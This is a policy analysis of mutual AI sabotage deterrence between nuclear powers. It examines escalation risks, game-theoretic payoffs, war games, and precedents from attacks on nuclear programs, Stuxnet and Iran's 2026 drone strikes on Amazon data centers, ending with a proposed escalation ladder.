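Missile attacks on data centers would kill people on the territory of a nuclear power. Mowshowitz thinks that launching missiles at many data centers would probably lead to full-scale war, and perhaps almost automatically to nuclear war. He also notes that a successful strike does not automatically lead to escalation. Both views are reasonable because they apply to attacks of different sizes. A government might tolerate the loss of one remote building, but delaying AI development by several years would require hitting dozens of targets.

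An attack on that scale would also be hard to confine to AI targets. To reach sites deep inside China, American aircraft and missiles would have to get past air defenses, so commanders would want to destroy radars, airfields and command posts first. A president who approved an attack on AI infrastructure could find that the military's plan was mostly an attack on China's armed forces, and Beijing would have no reason to see it differently.

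MacLean (2021) identified a similar problem in American planning for conventional war with China. Planners who assume that nuclear escalation is unlikely may choose plans and weapons that depend on attacking the mainland, and civilian leaders may refuse to order those attacks in a crisis. He wants the military to have effective options that don't require attacking the mainland. A government whose only plan for stopping a foreign AI project was a bombing campaign would likewise have to choose between doing nothing and ordering an extremely dangerous attack.

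After such a strike, the victim would have to decide whether to hit back on the attacker's own soil. Casualties would weigh heavily in that decision. If the attacker gave a warning so that workers could leave, the victim could more easily defend a limited response in public, but it would also have time to move equipment or strike first.

### Damage to military command and nuclear warning

Some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, so a country that detected one heading for a data center in Asia could not be sure which it carried.

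Sabotage of AI infrastructure could also disrupt military systems, because the two share resources such as power lines, communication cables and commercial computing. The US Defense Department buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which also run large AI data centers. An attack on one of these companies might interrupt military logistics or intelligence analysis, even if the attacker only wanted to stop a training run.

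A direct link to nuclear weapons is more doubtful, because there is no public evidence that the systems for detecting or ordering a nuclear launch depend on the data centers that train frontier models. Delaney notes that a state can air-gap its nuclear command system, physically disconnecting it from outside networks. The more plausible danger is that a commander loses ordinary communications during a crisis and cannot tell whether a cloud service has failed or a nuclear attack has begun.

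That commander's government would then have to decide whether to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. If it did, the attacker might do the same, even though it never meant to touch a military system. Backup communications would give the victim time to wait for better evidence. Attackers could reduce the risk by not targeting power and communication systems that the military also uses, but they would need to know which systems those were, and militaries keep much of that secret.

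An intrusion can cause alarm even if it damages nothing. Spying on a network often requires the same access as sabotaging it, so a government that found foreign code near its command systems would have to consider both explanations.

### Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

The contest over AI would be tied to nuclear weapons even if no attack touched a shared system, because states fear that advanced AI could take away their ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a strategic monopoly from subnuclear dominance, in which AI lets one state defeat its rivals in other ways while their nuclear deterrents still work. Subnuclear dominance could leave the weaker side with nuclear threats as its only effective tool, and so encourage it to make them earlier in a crisis.

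*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes several ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence before anyone has superintelligence. Large numbers of autonomous drones could attack command systems, or the weapons themselves, very quickly. AI could also help find missiles and submarines, and it could speed up military decisions, leaving people less time to notice mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might make some decisions more reliable.

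They add that even the impression of such capabilities could undermine deterrence. Nuclear powers would move closer to hair-trigger alert and would have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously.

Disarming a large nuclear power would be extremely difficult. Suppose an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 600 warheads. On average six would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only about 0.2%. The assumption of independence would fail if one discovery exposed many weapons at once, for example by revealing the position of every submarine. This is why strategists worry so much about a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide.

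Delaney also expects some warheads to survive an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, and Wildeford thinks that states behind in AI could harden their nuclear systems enough to retaliate. A RAND report on a possible war over Taiwan concludes that China already has a secure second-strike capability. These judgments are good reasons for calm, as is Fearon's account of how many things would have to go right for a disarming strike to succeed. But they would help only if leaders believed them while hearing about the other side's AI breakthroughs.

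A government that is sure it can retaliate can wait when it receives an alarming report. If it loses that confidence, it might move its missile launchers out of their bases, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or automate part of the decision. Suppose China learned of an intelligence recursion in the United States and dispersed its mobile missiles to protect them. American satellites would see the missiles moving, and Washington might put its bombers on alert, which would give China further evidence that an attack was coming. The two countries would then be in a nuclear crisis, even though each step was defensive and neither had sabotaged the other.

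Either side could interrupt this by explaining its movements in advance, or by relying on forces that don't need to change position in a crisis, such as submarines that are always at sea. It could also delay its own alert until it had evidence that the other side was attacking, not just afraid.

### A chip blockade and Taiwan

Early attacks on the chip supply chain can delay AI development more than attacks on data centers, and many of the most important plants are in Taiwan. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) studied Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act out the race to build advanced AI, and found that disrupting the supply chain slowed AI development but was destabilizing.

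Without firing a shot, China could try to stop chips from leaving Taiwan by announcing inspections of cargo ships and aircraft. The United States would have to decide whether to accept the inspections or send escorts. If it sent escorts, China would have to decide whether to let them through. If the two navies fired on each other, American commanders would want to attack the bases supporting the Chinese ships, and many of those bases are on the mainland.

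Washington would also have trouble working out what Beijing wanted. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so a blockade meant only to slow American AI would look the same as the first stage of an invasion. American planners would have to prepare for an invasion, and Beijing might take their preparations as a decision to fight for the island. Both sides would then be escalating inadvertently after China's deliberate blockade.

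Building chip plants outside Taiwan would reduce what China could gain from a blockade, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues recommend domestic manufacturing. But this would take years, and if the United States needed Taiwan's chips less, Beijing might think Washington was less likely to defend the island and become more willing to act against it for reasons unrelated to AI. In a crisis, the best opportunity to stop would come before the first shots, while China could still call its inspections temporary and the United States could negotiate over them without abandoning Taiwan.

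### A nuclear power with no AI project to protect

Russia could not slow the leading AI powers by cutting off their chips, and it has little prospect of catching up. It could try hacking or theft. If those failed, nuclear weapons would be the only major form of power in which Russia matched the leading countries, and Hendrycks and Khoja have suggested that it might then prefer preventive war.

Moscow would probably first demand that the leading project stop. American or Chinese leaders might well decide that it was bluffing, since starting a nuclear war over a computer program would look suicidal. According to Mowshowitz, a central way MAIM could fail is that nobody believes a real threat. Russia would then have to back down or make its threat believable, perhaps by moving nuclear weapons or testing one. Either step would be deliberate escalation, but it would result from the American or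 Chinese leaders misjudging how desperate Moscow was.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because Russia might fear domination by both countries. Offering Russia a share of the benefits and some part in inspections would give it a reason to hold back. The offer would have to come before any nuclear threat, because making it afterward would show every nuclear power that threats work.

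### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

Rehman and colleagues argued that a doctrine of sabotage would make war more likely. Its worst fault, in their view, is that both sides would commit themselves to starting a war over ambiguous conditions. They expected the two governments to study each other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

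Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection mistakes self-defense for aggression. They regard the bid for total dominance as the coercive act, and sabotage as a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack early under any policy, and that MAIM would at least add rules and inspections. They expect any outrage at the idea of disrupting a foreign AI project to fade, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

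*Against racing to AGI* supports part of this reply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among several separate catastrophic risks that racing increases, and they expect states that are falling behind to turn to sabotage and perhaps missile strikes. A race also raises tensions between rivals and leaves them less time to calm crises or negotiate. But the paper also suggests that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be part of the alternative to racing.

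They illustrate the incentives with a payoff table for two states. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and the other's are symmetrical:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

Supporters of racing would put the payoff when both states race at 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 1 to account for the added risks. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since it pays 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. But they note that some of the risks, such as human extinction, may be worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both race would fall below 0, and a state that was sure its rival would race should hold back. Each state would then have a reason to convince the other that it would never stop racing, which is dangerous between nuclear powers.

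A threat of sabotage can change the table in a better way. Suppose successful sabotage cuts the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 1, and let s be its chance of success. Holding back is better, provided the rival also holds back, when

4(1 − s) + s < 3, or s > 1/3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their numbers matters, so the exact threshold means little. Still, the example shows how sabotage could deter a state even if it might fail. In the earlier bet, halting a project was worth nothing, so sabotage had to be very likely to succeed to deter a state. Here, holding back is worth 3 because the rival also holds back. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is therefore much stronger if each state can see that the other is holding back.

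Mutual sabotage deterrence requires states to sabotage only bids for dominance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. If governments behave this way, sabotage becomes an ordinary form of competition, and a state gains no safety by staying behind a red line.

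### How much added risk would be worth it?

Hendrycks and Khoja can be right that the race creates the danger and still be wrong that MAIM reduces it. A doctrine of sabotage could prevent some bids for dominance while making war more likely when nobody is making one. Let r be the chance that a state makes a bid, w the chance of war if it does, and f the chance of war if nobody does. The total chance of war is

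rw + (1 − r)f.

Suppose that without the doctrine r is 40%, w is 20% and f is 1%, for a total of 8.6%. If the doctrine halves the chance of a bid to 20% and leaves w unchanged, it lowers the total as long as f stays below about 5.8%, which leaves room for a fair number of false alarms. But if the chance of a bid was only 10% without the doctrine, the total was 2.9%, and halving that chance to 5% still raises the total if f exceeds 2%.

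The doctrine is therefore more attractive when bids for dominance are likely. As of late 2026, there is little evidence that Washington or Beijing is making such a bid or expects the other to, so even a small increase in false alarms could outweigh the doctrine's benefit. This could change quickly if one of them started an intelligence recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja present inspections and regular discussion together with the threat of sabotage, but inspections and discussion should lower f, while the threat tends to raise it. Governments could in principle adopt inspections and discussion without threatening sabotage, as Mazarr more or less proposes. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that they would, because states will not readily open their data centers to inspection without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage provides one. This is the best part of their reply, but it depends on frightened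 governments becoming more open, when many would respond to the same threat with more secrecy.

### What war games can add

No state has fought a war over an AI project, so researchers use games to explore how one might begin. In Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play the governments and other main actors in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that when governments in the game think they are falling behind, they sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

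Predd and colleagues observed something similar in RAND's AGI crisis exercises, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. Both results fit the theory that beliefs about a decisive lead drive preventive attack, but they support it only modestly because many players will have known the theory beforehand.

The results also depend on who plays. In September 2026, War on the Rocks published an account of a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The organizers expected escalation because of earlier research, but the players staged nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. When the organizers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own goals in both rounds, so their restraint may not predict how leaders would act if they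 had already decided that they could not accept losing.

Games cannot measure the probability of war. If ten plays of a game all ended peacefully, the true chance of war in that game could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that figure would apply only to similar players under the same rules, who don't face the real consequences of a war. Games are much better at uncovering misunderstandings. After a simulation like Swaine's, the organizers can ask one team what it meant by a move and the other team how it interpreted that move, which governments can rarely do during a real crisis.

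## What do past attacks on nuclear programs and data centers show?

No government is known to have bombed a data center to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs, cyber sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026. The table shows how much delay each attack caused, how the target responded, and whether war followed.

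| Target | Attack | Delay | Retaliation | War |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's nuclear program, 1963–64 | The US considered one and held back | None | None | No |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air raid | Disputed | No direct reprisal | No |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli air raid | Syria never rebuilt it | None | No |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a cyberattack | Between almost none and two years | Probably cyberattacks on American banks | No |
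| Iran's enrichment plants, 2025 | Israeli and American bombing | Unknown | Missiles fired at Israel and an American base | Twelve days of war, then a larger war eight months later |
| Amazon data centers in the Gulf, 2026 | Iranian drones | Not the aim | Possibly a strike on an Iranian data center | Already under way |

### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to become the world's fifth nuclear power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that President Kennedy seriously considered using force to prevent it. The options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963, Kennedy's envoy raised the Chinese program with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. In September 1964, President Johnson's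 advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month.

American officials thought attacking China's nuclear program would do too much harm, and they also doubted that it was necessary. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. In the worked example of preventive war, this means that waiting would barely change America's prospects. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test. However, China was only catching up with the United States, whereas MAIM is about a rival that might pull permanently ahead.

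India and Pakistan came closer to the mutual threats that MAIM describes. Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. During the 1984 crisis, Pakistani officials considered attacking nuclear sites in India. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid could well have led to war.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

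Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two of the attacks took place in peacetime. Both were Israeli raids, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither led to war. But two cases are very weak evidence. Even if such raids led to war 78% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance that neither of two raids did.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked a nuclear program or seriously considered it. They found that governments were more likely to do so when they expected the other state to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, or when the target state had an authoritarian government. Another team later reproduced the result on violent conflict in the published version,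 Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), but because they used the original data and code, this confirms only the calculation and not the explanation.

The same analysis found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers, although both fears appear in accounts of individual decisions. Indian officials worried that attacking Kahuta would bring condemnation, and George W. Bush decided against a US strike on the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Such fears may tip a close decision without explaining the overall pattern. The targets also had no nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about whether fear of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack.

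Kreps and Fuhrmann also note that the attacks that delayed a nuclear program came well before the threat was imminent, but that is when international law offers the least justification for attacking. The same problem appeared in the modelling of strikes on AI chip plants.

Governments may still prefer to wait. An abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative describes a model in which a state watches a rival's nuclear program and attacks only when the program seems about to succeed. The accompanying evidence suggests that most outcomes are explained by the program's progress and what the other side's intelligence agencies believe about it. The model also implies that better monitoring can encourage proliferation, possibly because a government confident of noticing the last steps has less need to attack early, so its rival can take the early steps more safely. If the same were true of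 AI, inspections could reduce falsealarms but also make states more willing to start ambitious projects.

### Did bombing Osirak work?

Israel tried covert sabotage before it openly attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* describes how Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979, damaging the reactor cores before they could reach Iraq. Israel may also have been behind the murders of three engineers who worked for the program. On June 7, 1981, with the reactor nearing completion, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

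Iraq did not strike back. It was already fighting Iran, which had bombed the reactor in September 1980 but done only minor damage. Libya wanted to retaliate by attacking Israel's reactor at Dimona and asked Iraq for help, but Iraq showed little interest.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter doubts that it caused much delay at all, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its possible output varied widely:

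| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Even a very sophisticated bomb needs at least five kilograms of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build one that sophisticated. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from the French technicians at the reactor, which would have been hard because making enough plutonium for one bomb meant moving heavy uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter expects that France would have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

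Israel, which carried out the attack, had made an estimate eight times as high as the CIA's. When several governments watch the same project, the most alarmed one is the most likely to act, and it may be alarmed partly because it overestimates the danger. A similar bias could affect sabotage of AI projects, where estimates of a rival's progress are at least as uncertain.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid also triggered a covert weapons program that had not previously existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates Iraq's intention to build one to before the raid, citing an order that Saddam Hussein gave his scientists in December 1979, but he agrees that Saddam committed more resources after the raid and hid the work. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still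 had no bomb when the Gulf War began. Settling whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb would require knowing what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

An attack may stop a program or spur it on, depending on how advanced the program is. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and will face pressure to continue from people invested in the program. Syria was just starting out and did not rebuild, although its civil war gave it other reasons not to. The American and Chinese AI industries have clearly mastered their technology and have many people invested in it.

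### Stuxnet and the evidence on cyber escalation

Stuxnet was malicious code that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, linked to Stuxnet. Some American officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years. Skeptics pointed out that Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

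Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with force. For some time it seems not to have realized that anyone was sabotaging the Natanz plant. Security researchers found the code in 2010, after it had spread to computers elsewhere. Starting in late 2011, hackers disrupted the websites of dozens of American financial companies. American prosecutors said the hackers worked for Iran, and many analysts saw the attacks as a reply to Stuxnet and to sanctions. If so, Iran's retaliation was delayed and fairly mild. But Israel and the United States still saw a need for further action after Stuxnet, and they bombed Natanz in 2025.

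Research on other cyberattacks also points to restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014) that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyberattacks against each other between 2001 and 2011, and that these attacks were limited. In survey experiments published in 2019, Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

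Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain this pattern in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). A serious cyberattack takes long, secret preparation, so governments seldom have one ready when they want to answer a provocation. Its effects are usually limited and hard to predict. The Lonergans also argue that cyberattacks can help calm a crisis, because they let leaders respond without killing anyone. For example, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States disrupted Iranian computer systems.

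Lonergan and Lonergan's argument is good evidence against the idea that any cyberattack on an AI lab would quickly become a war. It is weaker evidence about a long campaign against a project that both sides consider decisive. Governments have mostly chosen cyberattacks that they expected the victim to tolerate, so the record doesn't show how a victim responds to one it feels it cannot tolerate. The argument also relies on cyberattacks taking a long time to prepare, and the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that AI is shortening that time.

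Even if none of 100 cyberattacks had led to war, the true chance of war could still be as high as 3% per attack, at the 95% confidence level. That risk would add up over a long campaign.

### Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the war that followed

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on June 12. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit.

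Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the bombing. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It has also lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the latest estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA meeting on November 19.

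The bombing may have delayed Iran's program for a long time, but outsiders cannot measure the delay. They know less about the program than they did before the attack, although the attackers presumably have secret intelligence.

Unlike Iraq in 1981, Iran retaliated at once, firing missiles at Israel and, after the American strikes, at an American air base in Qatar. Iran gave advance warning of the attack on the base, and a ceasefire followed within a day. This first round therefore stayed fairly limited, even though both sides had openly attacked each other's territory or forces.

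The peace lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack on February 28, 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, but before the new attack he said that Iran was restarting it. The stated American aims included changing the regime as well as preventing an Iranian bomb, so the 2025 strikes alone cannot explain the war. But those strikes did not settle the nuclear dispute, and the war was still not over in December 2026.

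In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear program was unlikely, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. That prediction had proved wrong by 2025, although Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had the experts to rebuild. The bombing destroyed more than their doubts suggested, but the missing uranium and the plant at Isfahan are the kind of problem they had in mind.

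### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

A commercial cloud network was among the first targets of Iranian retaliation in 2026. On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a third in Bahrain was damaged. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

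The details are less certain than the headlines suggested. RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, while Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had hit the site deliberately. RUSI places the attacks before sunrise, but Amazon first reported that objects hit one site at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time (4:30 a.m. Pacific), according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

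The strikes damaged buildings, cut power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to an AWS statement in Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026). AWS divides each region into at least three zones, and customers often rely on one zone to take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region suffered outages, and some AWS services were still unavailable ten days later.

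Six months later, AWS gave up on restoring its Bahrain region and one of the UAE zones. Customers lost any data stored only there, but most had already resumed work in other regions using backups or copied data (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure.

A few drones can disable a large data center for more than half a year, but the work done there can continue elsewhere. Moving a large training run would be harder than moving a bank's records, but an AI developer could keep copies of its models and code at other sites and resume training once it found enough chips.

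### Why Iran attacked them

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility for the attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The Fars news agency said the aim was to identify the data centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military uses Amazon Web Services, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but nobody has shown that it used these particular sites.

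The data centers Iran hit in the UAE and Bahrain may well not have held American military data. An analysis from Georgia Tech (2026) cites researchers at Just Security, a law and policy journal, who note that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless they have special authorization. RUSI thinks Iran could not have known what the data centers were running. It suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, send a message to supporters of the American military and disrupt daily life. The Georgia Tech analysis adds a simpler possibility, that Iran hit the data centers because they were large, fragile and undefended. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels.

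The threats widened about ten days after the first strikes, when an Iranian news agency listed the regional facilities of major American technology companies as enemy infrastructure. On March 31, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and others as targets. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain the next day, and on April 2 Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

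Iran also lost a data center on March 11, when a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah. The timing fits retaliation in kind, but the United States and Israel were already bombing many targets in Iran, so the strike could equally have been part of that wider campaign.

None of these strikes was meant to stop a frontier AI project, and all took place during a war already under way. They are good evidence that data centers are easy to damage and that governments at war will attack them. But they cannot show how a government at peace would respond to such a strike, since nobody can separate the reaction to these strikes from the reaction to the rest of the war.

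### Were the strikes legal?

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish between military and civilian targets. They may attack a data center that an army runs for itself, but not one that serves only civilians. A dual-use site, which serves both, can become a lawful target if attacking it brings a real military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive relative to that advantage. That harm can include outages and lost data as well as deaths.

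In *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says the AWS sites were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. RUSI is more cautious about the general rule, because cloud companies don't disclose who their customers are or where each customer's work runs. An attacker would struggle to prove that a site served an army. The work can also move elsewhere within hours, which reduces the military advantage of destroying the building.

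A site that trains frontier models raises the same difficulty, because its owner might sell the same model to the public and to an army. But a peacetime attack would first raise the question of whether the attacker may legally use force at all. The UN Charter permits self-defense against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is imminent. A forecast that a rival will become dominant in a year or two meets neither test. A government that attacked early enough to cause a long delay would therefore probably be breaking international law, and other countries might side with its victim.

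### What carries over to the United States and China

The biggest difference is that most past targets had no nuclear weapons. Attacks on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state are very rare. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States never launched them. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites during their 1969 border crisis, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not attack.

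This restraint is the best historical reason to think that the United States and China would not bomb each other's data centers. It is not conclusive, because once a rival had nuclear weapons, an attack could no longer prevent what the attacker feared most. Under MAIM, the target already has nuclear weapons, but an attack could still prevent it from developing the AI that the attacker fears.

An American attack on China would fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's historical patterns better than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought each other in the Korean War, which fits the patterns in either case, but only the American attack would target an authoritarian state. These patterns come from attacks on states without nuclear weapons, though, so they should carry little weight here.

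Israel's successful raids each destroyed a single building that the target could not easily replace. The United States and China have many data centers, and each could move its remaining AI work to new ones. Iran is the closer comparison, because it had several sites and its own experts. After years of sabotage and a bombing campaign, the attackers still could not be sure that they had stopped Iran's program.

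An attack on an AI program would probably also lead to a loss of inspections, as the 2025 bombing did. The attacked country would have strong reason to hide what remained of its program, so its rival would know much less when deciding whether to strike again than it did before the first strike.

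## Can an agreed escalation ladder keep sabotage limited?

In most past attacks on nuclear programs, the attacker decided how far to go and the target had to guess whether more was coming. MAIM's proponents want rival governments to discuss beforehand the order in which hostile acts would escalate. A government hit by a mild act could then recognize it as mild and change course before anything worse happened. The United States and China have not publicly agreed on any such order.

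### The five rungs

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes five kinds of hostile act, from least to most severe. Each step up crosses a threshold that changes the character of the conflict:

| Rung | What the attacker does | Threshold crossed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Finds out what a rival's project is doing | None, since states already spy on each other |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades a training run or chip production | From watching to interfering |
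| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disables a data center or its power supply | From deniable to open |
| Kinetic strike | Destroys a data center or power plant by physical force | From hacking to armed attack |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | From one project to the whole country |

The paper treats kinetic strikes as something leaders might consider if milder acts failed, but probably would not need.

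Even the lowest rung can affect the balance of power. In a comment under Wildeford's essay, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

The paper also recommends that each side's readiness to commit sabotage be common knowledge, because a threat cannot deter a government that doesn't know about it. A government that expects sabotage in response to a certain kind of project is also less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. In TIME, the same authors urge Washington to make clear its position on destabilizing foreign projects.

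According to Mowshowitz, this requires every major power to take superintelligence seriously and be confident that at least one other does too. Each must also expect that a rival will try to stop any bid for superintelligence, and that the attempt will either succeed or end in total war. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. A state that makes the same bet about AI will not take the ladder's lower rungs as a serious warning.

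### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's thresholds

The escalation ladder comes from Cold War nuclear strategy. The American strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), described 44 rungs between a minor crisis and all-out nuclear war. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung 15. Kahn wanted to show that escalation need not be an unstoppable rush, because leaders have choices at every rung.

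Kahn did not expect every crisis to follow his escalation ladder. In a passage reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, he also compares escalation to an elevator in a department store with seven floors. Each floor has several options of varying intensity, so a government that wants to add pressure can often choose another option on the same floor.

The lower rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder include diplomatic gestures, formal declarations and unfriendly but legal acts. The MAIM ladder goes straight from spying to sabotage. Barnett and Scher ask what options governments could add to it, and protests, sanctions and export controls are obvious candidates. A government could use them to show alarm without damaging anything.

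The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can observe limits without negotiating them. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the other person to think of it too. Enemies can settle on a limit in war in the same way if it is simple and stands out. For example, both sides can recognize a limit of no poison gas, but a limit of only a little gas leaves them guessing how much is allowed and where.

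If AI powers sabotage each other, the limits most likely to stand out are using no explosives, killing nobody and attacking only AI projects. A two-month limit on delaying the rival would be much weaker, because neither side could measure the delay during the attack.

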